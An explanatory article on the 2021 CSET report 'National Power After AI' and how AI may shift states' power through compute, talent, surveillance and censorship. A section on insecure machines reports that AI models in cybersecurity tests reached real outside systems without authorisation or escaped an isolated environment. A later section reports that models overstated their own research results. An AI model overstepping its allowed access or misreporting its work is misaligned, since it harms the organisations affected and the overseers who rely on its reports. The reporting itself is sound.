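# "National Power After AI": the 2021 CSET report on how artificial intelligence changes the power of states

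## What is the report, and how does it say technology changes national power?

*National Power After AI* (2021), by Matthew Daniels and Ben Chang, is a short report on how artificial intelligence may alter the relative power of states, written with the rivalry between the United States and China in mind. The report comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation founded at Georgetown University in 2019 to study the security effects of new technologies. Daniels and Chang argue that AI will do more than strengthen states' existing armies and economies. They expect it to change which assets make a state powerful and some of the aims states pursue.

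Both authors come from the part of the American defence world that studies long rivalries. Daniels, an engineer with a Stanford doctorate who previously worked at NASA, has advised the director of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that compares the United States with its competitors over the long run. The U.S. Department of War also lists him as its first technical director for machine learning and AI. He had left CSET for a government post by the time the report came out. Chang was CSET's first Andrew W. Marshall Fellow. Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment for about four decades.

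Chang was also completing a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on AI and the US-China balance of power. In the dissertation, dated a month before the report, Chang (2021) simulated a nuclear war between the two countries. He found that AI-aided tracking of mobile launchers cut the area the United States would have to destroy in a disarming first strike by a factor of ten to a hundred. The report is a conceptual essay and contains no such modelling. Daniels and Chang say that it "benefitted directly" from a summer study on AI that the Office of Net Assessment held in 2016. They credit Richard Danzig, who sat on a review board for a Pentagon summer study that year, with drawing their attention to one of the report's main ideas, that machines are starting to help with mental labour in the organised way that they once began to help with physical labour.

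Daniels and Chang use a broad definition of AI from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon: "information processing techniques and technologies used to perform a goal-oriented task", together with the means to reason towards that task. In an appendix they define it more loosely as machines that can make decisions relatively well under uncertainty. They also distinguish AI from autonomy, which means handing over decisions to someone or something else. A landmine, for example, is autonomous but not intelligent, while an information system that helps a pilot may be intelligent but not autonomous. Because the definition is broad, the argument has not become dated along with any one kind of system. But the definition also groups together face recognition, trading algorithms and language models, which need not affect a state's power in the same way.

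### The race view

Daniels and Chang say many analyses assume that AI makes each side's existing assets somewhat better. In their illustration, aircraft, businesses and whole nations become 10 percent faster and stronger. On this view, competition is a race won by whichever side uses the most AI soonest. Daniels and Chang do not name anyone who holds this view, so it is hard to tell whether anyone believes it in such a simple form.

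"National Power After AI" objects to the race view on two grounds. The view leaves out the costs, accident risks and new weaknesses an enemy can exploit that come with adopting AI. It also assumes that the contest itself will stay the same. The report argues that over the longer term, AI will change both how nations create power and why they use it against each other, so strategists are planning for a game in which "the field, the players, the ball, and the rules could be changing".

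Someone who holds the race view could accept the objection about risk. Accidents and successful attacks reduce the gains from AI, so a careful adopter may beat a hasty one, but there is still a race. The objection about the contest is more serious because, if it is right, a list of today's important assets can't show who is ahead. Daniels and Chang call it the more important of the two, and nearly all of their theory supports it.

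"National Power After AI" opens with two historical examples. Between the world wars, the German army developed Blitzkrieg, a new way of fighting that relied on motor vehicles and radios, and gained more from the reorganisation than from the machines alone. The Industrial Revolution had wider effects because it made raw materials and factories central to power. It came in waves over decades, and the report considers it revolutionary because of the size of the eventual change, not its speed. The report suggests that the replacement of human mental labour by machines may eventually reach a similar scale.

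### Why power resists measurement

Daniels and Chang define power as a state's relative capability to achieve what it wants in international affairs. Because power is relative, a state can lose it without losing anything it owns. They draw the elements of power from Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the academic study of international relations, who listed nine in 1948: geography, resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, national morale, the quality of diplomacy and the quality of government.

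Scholars have long tried to turn such a list into a number. *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power* (Höhn, 2011), the survey on which Daniels and Chang rely, collects 69 working formulas. The oldest dates from 1741, and the rest date from between 1936 and 2010. They use between two and 236 variables. The designers chose the variables' weights arbitrarily in 73 percent of the formulas and derived them purely from mathematics or statistics in only 17 percent. The rest draw on surveys of how people perceive power.

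Two of the best-known measures of national power differ even on whether a larger population, by itself, makes a country stronger. The Composite Index of National Capability, which many war researchers use, averages a country's share of the world total in six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. The political scientist Michael Beckley objects that measures like this count a country's assets and ignore its burdens, such as the people it must feed and police. He proposes multiplying gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per person. If a country gained ten million people and its output stayed the same, its Composite Index score would rise and its score on Beckley's measure would fall.

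Daniels and Chang conclude that no measure of national power is both universal and useful, chiefly because power depends on context. An army that excels at large battles may be poor at fighting insurgents. The elements of power can also combine in unexpected ways. In an example they borrow from Andrew Marshall, Japan in 1938 had roughly half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one in wartime. With those rough figures, Beckley's formula gives Japan a fiftieth of the American score. One could have guessed from the totals that Japan would lose the war, as it did, but not how dangerous an opponent it would be.

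A second example, the American colonies' victory over the British Empire, is weaker than it looks. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns against confusing power with its successful use. Few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it failed to get what it wanted there. Power makes success more likely but does not guarantee it, so an upset does not prove that the measure of power was wrong.

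Studies of many cases provide better evidence. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested the capability ratio, the standard way of comparing two states' military strength, against the outcomes of military disputes. It predicted them barely better than random guessing. This supports Daniels and Chang, but the study also gives reason to be less pessimistic than they are. Using machine learning on the same underlying data, Carroll and Kenkel built a score that predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better. Much of the old measure's weakness therefore came from how it combined the data, and a measure made for one narrow question can work.

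Kitchen similarly argues that a single total of national power makes "little or no sense", because warships, diplomats and bank reserves have no common unit and a state cannot readily convert one into another. He cites Nigeria, whose GDP rose by 89 percent overnight in 2014 when its statisticians revised their method. Any formula built on GDP would have shown the country becoming far more powerful overnight. He still recommends using numbers within a single domain, such as finance or technology, but only after asking how the thing counted produces influence there. He adds that practitioners of net assessment have long distrusted overall scores and preferred many separate studies. Daniels and Chang belong to that tradition and also advise analysts to diagnose each competition separately.

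### The evolutionary view and its three channels

The core of the evolutionary view is that if power depends on context, a change of context can redistribute it. Daniels and Chang compare a major innovation, once it has spread widely, to a change in the natural environment such as a volcanic eruption or the start of an ice age. Each state meets the new conditions with the population, resources, institutions, character and policies it already has. Former handicaps may become useful, and former strengths may become burdens. States then gain or lose relative power because some adapt faster and better than others.

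The argument depends on the innovation spreading widely. While only one state has a technology, having it is the advantage, and the race view describes the situation well enough. Once every state can get it, they differ only in how well their traits suit it. The biological comparison does not hold much further than this, because states seldom die out and, unlike species, can change their traits on purpose.

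Daniels and Chang divide the effects of an innovation into three channels. In the first, the innovation introduces **new elements** of power. Railways made access to steel far more important, as the internal combustion engine did for oil and nuclear weapons did for uranium. A new element can also be a feature of a society's culture, organisations or economy.

The second channel is **changed factors**, meaning existing sources of power that become more or less important. In the report's examples, Mongol light cavalry made remoteness a weaker defence, and modern navies made oceans a weaker one. Ballistic missiles made armies less protective, because an attacker no longer had to defeat a country's army before threatening its people. Industrialisation, by contrast, made the inventiveness of scientists and engineers more important.

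The third channel is **altered goals**, which Daniels and Chang call perhaps the least obvious. States keep the same ultimate ends, such as survival and prosperity, but an innovation can make one route to them easier or more rewarding than another. Before the Industrial Revolution, farming and manufacturing productivity rose little, so taking land was a primary way for a group to become richer and safer. Afterwards, a state could grow by applying new technology and trading. Daniels and Chang think conquest became rarer for many reasons, and that greater kindness alone doesn't explain the change.

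Much of this history comes from earlier work cited in the endnotes. The points about railways, steel and the Mongols come from a 1999 article by Emily Goldman and Richard Andres on how military innovations spread and affect the international system. The account of conquest before industry comes from Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), a study of how leading powers rise and fall. Gilpin deliberately left morale and the quality of leadership out of his definition of power, whereas Daniels and Chang include national character and institutions. Their own contribution is the sorting into three channels and the application to AI.

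These channels can overlap. Steel mattered to armies long before railways, so it is a new element of power only in the sense that its importance rose steeply. The channels can also have opposing effects. In 1938, industrial Japan was in the second year of a war of conquest in China. Industry had given it a way to grow rich without conquest, but also a need for oil and ore that it lacked at home. A new element of power can therefore revive an old goal such as conquest, a possibility that Daniels and Chang do not discuss.

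### A worked example

An invented example shows what Daniels and Chang mean by the "coefficients" of power. Two states, Northland and Southland, have only two assets, population and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems). Each asset has a score in points, and a state's power is the weighted sum of its two scores.

| | Population | Compute | Power when population weighs 0.8 and compute 0.2 | Power when population weighs 0.3 and compute 0.7 |
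|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 80 | 20 | 68 | 38 |
| Southland | 40 | 50 | 42 | 47 |

Northland starts well ahead but falls behind when the weight on population drops below three sevenths, or about 0.43. Neither state's population or stock of chips has changed, so an analyst who tracked only those holdings would miss the shift.

In this weighted sum, a new element is an asset whose weight used to be close to zero, and a changed factor is one whose weight rises or falls. Altered goals do not fit into the sum, because they change what the power is for, and a different purpose would need different weights.

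The example also shows that states still have reason to race under the evolutionary view. Under the new weights, Northland can regain the lead by raising its compute from 20 points to 33. The theory helps states judge which assets are worth racing for.

### Can the theory be tested?

The theory in "National Power After AI" can hardly be tested as it stands. Daniels and Chang give no weights to the assets and no dates for any shift beyond a general horizon of decades, and they describe no result that would show the theory to be wrong. Because the weights are left open, almost any outcome fits. For example, a populous country's gains could be explained by population keeping its value, and its losses by AI eroding that value. Chang's dissertation is easier to test because it makes a claim that events could contradict. He concludes that American and allied control of advanced chip production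 would almost certainly let the United States make better use of AI-enabled autonomous weapons for at least ten years, if those weapons prove decisive.

Daniels and Chang call the report "a first step" and describe its proposals about AI as "not definitive or complete results, but a starting place for broader thinking". This defence is partly reasonable, because Carroll and Kenkel could estimate their weights from a long record of past disputes, and in 2021 there was no such record for AI. A framework can also help analysts notice things they would have missed. But it cannot support the specific claims that Daniels and Chang make within it. They write that population may come to matter less and scientific talent more, which at least gives a direction for each change, but each claim needs its own evidence.

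The report received some press coverage, but sustained scholarly discussion of it is hard to find. Brad Glosserman, a foreign-policy analyst, called it an "intriguing new study" in The Japan Times in August 2021. He summarised the three channels and concluded that allied governments should coordinate their technology policies. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint on US-China rivalry, argued that scholars still tend to treat AI as a discrete capability rather than as something that reshapes the sources of power.

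## What does AI add to national power, and what does it make count for more or less?

Daniels and Chang list four things a state needs to adopt AI: data, AI scientists and engineers, compute, and organisations adapted to the technology. They treat all four as new elements of power and examine compute and organisations in detail. Their two examples of existing factors that AI makes more or less important are population and scientific talent.

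### Compute

American governments have long used large computers to analyse nuclear detonations and break codes. Daniels and Chang expect AI to widen the demand for computing power. Armies have little real data on some kinds of combat, so they may train systems in simulations, which need computing power in place of that data. Data centres may combine intelligence from many sensors, while autonomous vehicles will need onboard chips to make better decisions than the enemy's vehicles. The ability to use computing power on a large scale "could become a new primary term" in a state's influence.

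*National Power After AI* relies mainly on the growth of compute as evidence. It says that the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It also says that compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that it dates to 2018. The second figure comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. The two figures agree, since a 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each. Counted from autumn 2012, that period ends in late 2017, when DeepMind actually published AlphaGo Zero.

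However, growth in training compute had already slowed by 2021. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the old pace, it would have taken several hundred times as much. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is slower than the report's rate, which works out at more than elevenfold a year, but it has still multiplied training compute by about 10,000 over that period.

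Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

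The American lead also depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Daniels and Chang partly anticipated this, since they expected chip-making to make Taiwan and South Korea more important as trading partners.

A large lead in chips has so far produced only a short lead in model quality. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts US compute at roughly seven times China's and the leading US labs only six to nine months ahead. These figures can be reconciled. According to the Center for a New American Security's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold saving each year. If the compute used in training runs also grows fivefold a year, the effective compute behind the best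 models grows about 14-fold. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the compute is about nine months behind. The estimate assumes that both countries grow at the same pace and devote the same share of their chips to training. It also leaves out what Chinese labs learn from American models, which would shorten the gap.

The larger benefit of compute may be how much AI a country can run. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months' lead in research. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. This argument gets stronger as AI gets better at working alone, and it is the best case for the claim that compute is now a primary source of power. Clancy and Naugle (2026),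 in *AI Sovereignty*, go further and build a model in which a nation's total computing power determines its power in AI, but this is an assumption of the model, not evidence for the claim. They also note that data centres are physical targets, and cite Iran's use of drones against them.

### Whose compute is it?

Daniels and Chang barely consider who owns the chips. They treat the choice between government supercomputers and commercial cloud services as a question of convenience. They note that government supercomputers, such as the Department of Energy's, mostly serve other purposes and have security rules that make them hard to share, so commercial cloud services may suit the government better.

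Control of AI computing power has shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Many AI developers rent chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of those they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

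A state can tax, regulate and buy time on the compute it hosts, but it can't always direct how that compute is used. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. Segal also compares the roughly $3.3 billion Washington put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with the more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

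Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. This is less worrying than it sounds, because if the five companies split their 71 percent of the world's compute equally, each would have about 14 percent, more than China's entire share of roughly a tenth. But those companies also use their chips for advertising, search and paying customers, and a government would have to persuade or compel them to use the chips for anything else. If power is what a state can achieve, American compute should count towards American power only to the extent that the government can use it or the wider economy benefits from it.

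### Organisations and insecure machines

A state that has the ingredients of a new technology may still use them poorly. The US Air Force preferred crewed bombers, and Daniels and Chang note that it adopted intercontinental missiles only under direct pressure from President Eisenhower. Even after Napoleon's victories, many European states refused to copy his mass army because it threatened the social hierarchy inside their own forces. Medium-sized powers may sometimes adapt faster than large ones.

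The report singles out two organisational tasks that AI requires. The first is building data pipelines, the steps that turn raw records into data a machine can learn from. An army has to gather readings from many kinds of sensor, put them into a common form, label them (marking an image as a tank or a lorry, for example) and remove errors. It then has to keep checking the data for tampering, because an enemy who slips false examples into the training data can change what the system learns, an attack known as data poisoning.

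The other task is managing security. An adversarial example is an input, such as a visual pattern or a sound, that makes a finished system malfunction. In model inversion, an attacker uses the system to reconstruct its training data, which may be private or classified. Accidents are also a danger, because engineers often can't tell why a deep learning model behaves as it does. Daniels and Chang quote the computer scientist Michael Jordan, who compared large AI systems to bridges built before civil engineering was a rigorous discipline. They want militaries to invest in testing and verification before relying on such systems.

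"National Power After AI" predicts that for the next two or three decades, AI systems will resemble information technology in the 1990s, "so valuable that they will be used despite substantial design and security issues". It speculates that attacks on AI could become a separate area of competition, as electronic warfare did after the invention of radar.

Events in 2026 provided an early test of this forecast. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four occurred during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is normal for such tests, they were running without the safeguards of the released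 versions.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant records, and the company did not discover the fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that OpenAI had disclosed a similar case nine days earlier, in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

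The incidents support the report's forecast that people will go on using AI despite its flaws, although five years is too short to judge a claim about two or three decades. They also support its emphasis on organisations, since a configuration error and slow detection caused much of the damage. But the report's list of dangers doesn't cover them well. Poisoning, adversarial examples and inversion all need an attacker, and these incidents had none. The models themselves took the harmful steps during testing, which the report recommends as a remedy. The implications for the balance between states are also unclear. The companies involved are among the most advanced in the world, so good organisation may be a smaller advantage than the report suggests, or it may be an advantage that nobody has yet.

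### Population

Daniels and Chang give two military examples of routine mental work that AI could take over: diagnosing what repairs a vehicle needs and searching intelligence images. A force could then keep operating with fewer people, and autonomous weapons could reduce the number it must send into combat. Planners might come to count autonomous systems, and the domestic supply of AI chips, as they once counted soldiers and men of military age. This would help rich countries with ageing populations. Population still matters, and Daniels and Chang claim only that AI "may further erode" its importance.

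Chang's dissertation supports the idea of counting chips with a forecast, based on supply-chain data, of an American advantage in autonomous weapons. China could try to divert chips from its civilian industry or use older ones, but he judged that both would probably fail for technical reasons. In his nuclear simulation, an American first strike succeeded if Chinese forces were at low or medium alert, although China has countermeasures available.

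Later figures support the part about supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The weak point is Chang's condition that such weapons prove decisive, because a small drone can also fly on cheap commercial electronics, which China is very good at making.

The war in Ukraine has so far given little evidence that unmanned weapons free an army from needing people. Drones were everywhere at the front in April 2024, when President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a law lowering the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25. But most of those drones needed a human pilot, so the war is a poor test of full autonomy.

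Civilian work is changing faster. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The projects are all computer work, so the score doesn't measure the share of a country's jobs that AI could do. But it does make it hard to dismiss the idea that AI could substitute for people in office work.

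If AI replaces workers, though, compute gains most of the importance that population loses, and this changes which countries benefit. Daniels and Chang name Japan and Western Europe among the ageing societies that AI could help. But in May 2025, according to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal roles in large AI clusters. They can rent AI labour from American companies, and their economies may gain a great deal, but they would then depend on foreign suppliers for part of their workforce.

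### Scientists and engineers

The report describes three ways AI will contribute to science on a large scale. AI can make discoveries directly, especially where the task is searching a huge number of possibilities. It can run laboratories in which robots carry out the experiments. And it can give researchers easier access to existing knowledge by translating papers and extracting findings from millions of articles. Daniels and Chang compare this last effect to that of the printing press, which spared scholars from having to travel between libraries.

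"National Power After AI" concludes that AI will multiply what good scientists can do, and should therefore favour countries that already have many of them or can attract them, as railways favoured countries with steel. Its leading example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shape of proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods do. Another is a system that Google used to arrange the components of its next generation of AI chips.

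The conclusion holds only if AI and scientists are complements, so that each makes the other more productive. Suppose Northland, from the earlier example, has 100 scientists and Southland has 50, each producing one unit of research. If AI triples what each scientist produces, Northland's lead grows from 50 units to 150. Now suppose AI can do the research alone, and Southland has the chips to run 400 artificial scientists while Northland can run only 100. Southland then leads by 450 to 200, and its shortage of human talent hardly matters. Even AlphaFold is ambiguous, because it made biologists in general more productive by replacing skilled laboratory work that some of them used to do.

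For now, most of the evidence suggests that AI complements human researchers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools like AlphaFold. According to Globaia, the AI evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI. The gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

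In mathematics, by contrast, humans already contribute little to some work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that the model "far outpaced" him near the end. A month earlier OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted hundreds of manuscripts as a result, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

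Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) found that models were much less able to work independently in AI research. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Mathematics is probably different because a computer can check a proof step by step, while a new training method has to be tested in slow, noisy and expensive experiments. Most of science is closer to the second case. The CSET report's claim about talent therefore still holds for most fields, but it may eventually stop being true, and in mathematics that could happen soon.

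Compute and talent also influence each other, so they are hard to weigh separately. Wang writes that Chinese researchers go to American labs partly because they get much more compute there. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented.

### Which countries lead?

Daniels and Chang name eleven countries that generally lead in compute, data, talent and useful organisational change: the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada, Taiwan, Israel, France, Germany and Russia. They give no scores and admit that any ranking would be debatable. The list also doesn't show how far the United States and China are ahead of the rest.

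India and the Gulf states are missing, though Segal counts both among today's middle powers in AI. Also missing is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. The Gulf is the most interesting omission. CNAS describes a May 2025 agreement that includes plans to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, alongside more than $80 billion of AI investment between Saudi Arabia and the United States. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia started with many AI scientists, but they had money, available energy and governments that could approve construction quickly, none of which is among the report's four factors.

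## Could AI change what states try to do?

The least familiar claim in "National Power After AI" is that AI may change states' intermediate goals, as industrialisation did, by making different kinds of conduct easier or harder. Daniels and Chang worry that states could move broadly towards authoritarian rule, or make greater use of information warfare against foreign populations and economies.

If AI makes mass surveillance or foreign propaganda cheaper, a government that once thought it not worth the money may take it up, which would be a changed aim in the report's sense. A government that was already doing these things would only have found a cheaper means to the same end. Surveillance and propaganda grow in either case, so their growth alone is not enough to tell whether a government's aims have changed.

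### The cost of watching one more citizen

Daniels and Chang's argument is about labour. They do not think that most technologies inherently favour freedom or tyranny. They cite research on Stasi records by Andreas Lichter and colleagues, who found that more than 1.5 percent of East Germany's population worked for the secret police as staff or informers. The same share of China's 1.4 billion people would be about 21 million.

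A police force of this kind needs another 150,000 watchers for every ten million extra citizens. An automated system that combines cameras, social media posts and bank records is expensive to build, but covering each extra citizen mostly takes more storage and computing power. Fear of Stasi informers, who were people's colleagues, friends and relatives, also damaged trust and, on some evidence, economic activity. Daniels and Chang think machines would plausibly avoid this damage, though they call the point speculative.

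Daniels and Chang add that surveillance and AI development can reinforce each other. Surveillance produces data, the data helps firms build better systems, and better systems make it worthwhile to collect more data. If AI also lets rulers keep control without giving up the growth that free markets bring, authoritarian rule will look more workable. They call this an "authoritarian temptation" for the many states whose systems of government are still malleable.

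### Evidence from Chinese police forces

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested much of this argument on face recognition in China. It combined 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. Police forces bought more face-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem, since conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people protest. They checked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more AI.

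One standard deviation more police AI (a considerably larger stock, but not an extreme one) cut the effect of such weather by a quarter, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about half. AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by bodies outside the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments.

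The study also supports the argument about labour. Police forces that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The evidence on firms is also consistent with the feedback loop. Firms that won police contracts in places with recent unrest had produced about 49 percent more software two years later, including software for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues attribute this partly to the government data that came with the contracts.

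They do not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. Face recognition also suits the feedback loop well, because police cameras collect exactly the data its developers need. Police footage is much less useful to developers of language models, which learn largely from text.

### Language models as censors

Language models have since helped automate work that requires some understanding of what people write. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of China's online censorship. Systems scan huge volumes of material and delete banned items within seconds. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement.

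Chinese law makes companies censor their own services, which has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell these tools to smaller firms, and competition pushes the price down. Under a 2025 national standard, AI developers must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and must test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

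Some of this censorship spreads abroad through the models. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's R1 model avoids politically charged questions in several languages. Models that other developers train on R1's output also avoid them. A foreign company can therefore import Chinese restrictions without buying surveillance equipment or intending to censor anyone.

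### Who buys surveillance technology?

Daniels and Chang report that more than 80 countries have adopted Chinese surveillance technology since 2008. They expect China to keep exporting it to authoritarian governments through the 2020s and 2030s. The figure of 80 countries is supported by later data in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, for which Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, starting from a list that Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

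The table shows how many deals the average importing country made with each of the two.

| Type of importing country | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracy or autocracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

China's surveillance AI customers are much more mixed than the phrase "exporting authoritarianism" suggests, but they tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies. The tilt is clearer in comparison with China's other high-technology exports, which go about equally to these countries and to mature democracies. Relative to those exports, an autocracy or weak democracy was 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy Chinese surveillance AI, although the margin of error is wide. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy it in years of domestic unrest, while mature democracies showed no such pattern.

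The figures count announced deals, so a small contract counts the same as a system for a whole capital city. Beraja and colleagues could find prices for only about 5 percent of the deals. China does not supply all the technology that authoritarian states use. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that American technology companies abroad often accommodate such governments and sometimes actively support them. A state can evidently also use a rival's AI for intelligence work. In September 2026, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that had been misusing Claude.

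### Could AI make state control of markets cheaper?

Daniels and Chang also suggest, more tentatively, that AI may reduce the damage governments do when they intervene in markets. They do not expect it to make central planning workable. The classic objection to planning is that optimising a whole economy is too large a problem to solve. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in an essay the report cites, estimated that with standard methods the computation required grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of products, so doubling the products would multiply the computation by about eleven. Daniels and Chang think that even if this problem could be solved, corruption and the way organisations behave would make full planning fail.

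"National Power After AI" makes the narrower claim that AI could help a state forecast better. Amazon, Uber and Taobao use machine learning to match supply with demand, California uses AI to predict electricity demand, and Walmart's internal logistics resemble a small planned economy. A ministry with similar tools might make fewer mistakes when setting subsidies or production targets.

The comparison with Walmart leaves out that the company's planning works because it buys and sells at prices set by other people's choices and loses money when it guesses wrong. A government that overrides prices destroys some of the information it would need to plan well, and it can keep a failing policy going for years. Daniels and Chang think the greatest difficulty may be that planners' goals vary, which better forecasts would not solve. They give no example of a state that intervened more, or more successfully,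 because of AI, so this is the weakest part of their argument about control.

### How AI can mislead a ruler

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may harm the autocrats who rely on it. In their account, autocrats already struggle to learn what their subjects think, because people are afraid to tell them. An algorithm trained on what frightened people say and do will produce similarly distorted results that appear objective. If officials act on those results, their actions shape the next round of data, and the ruler becomes more confident in a false picture.

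Eddie Yang tested a related idea in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, using data on Chinese censorship. The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurately AI identified content to censor, because people had stopped writing the things it needed to learn from. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say what they thought. More data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but material from freer countries helped. This directly challenges the feedback loop in the CSET report, since surveillance can increase the quantity of data while making it less informative.

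Even with good data, a system that looks for rare threats makes many mistakes. Suppose that one in 10,000 of China's 1.4 billion people, or 140,000 people, is organising serious opposition. An unrealistically good system might catch 99 percent of them and wrongly flag only 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 139,000 organisers and 14 million other people, so about 99 in every 100 suspects would be innocent. Checking them by hand would use up much of the labour that automation saved.

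Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the resulting choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If a regime flags more people, it punishes more innocents and provokes a backlash, but if it flags fewer, it misses real opponents. They expect governments to swing between the two, and point to China's sudden retreat from its zero-covid policy after the protests of November 2022. That example is weak evidence about AI, because the lockdowns were a policy that leaders chose, not the output of a prediction system. The dilemma also matters less to a regime that doesn't mind punishing innocent people, or that mainly wants everyone to feel watched.

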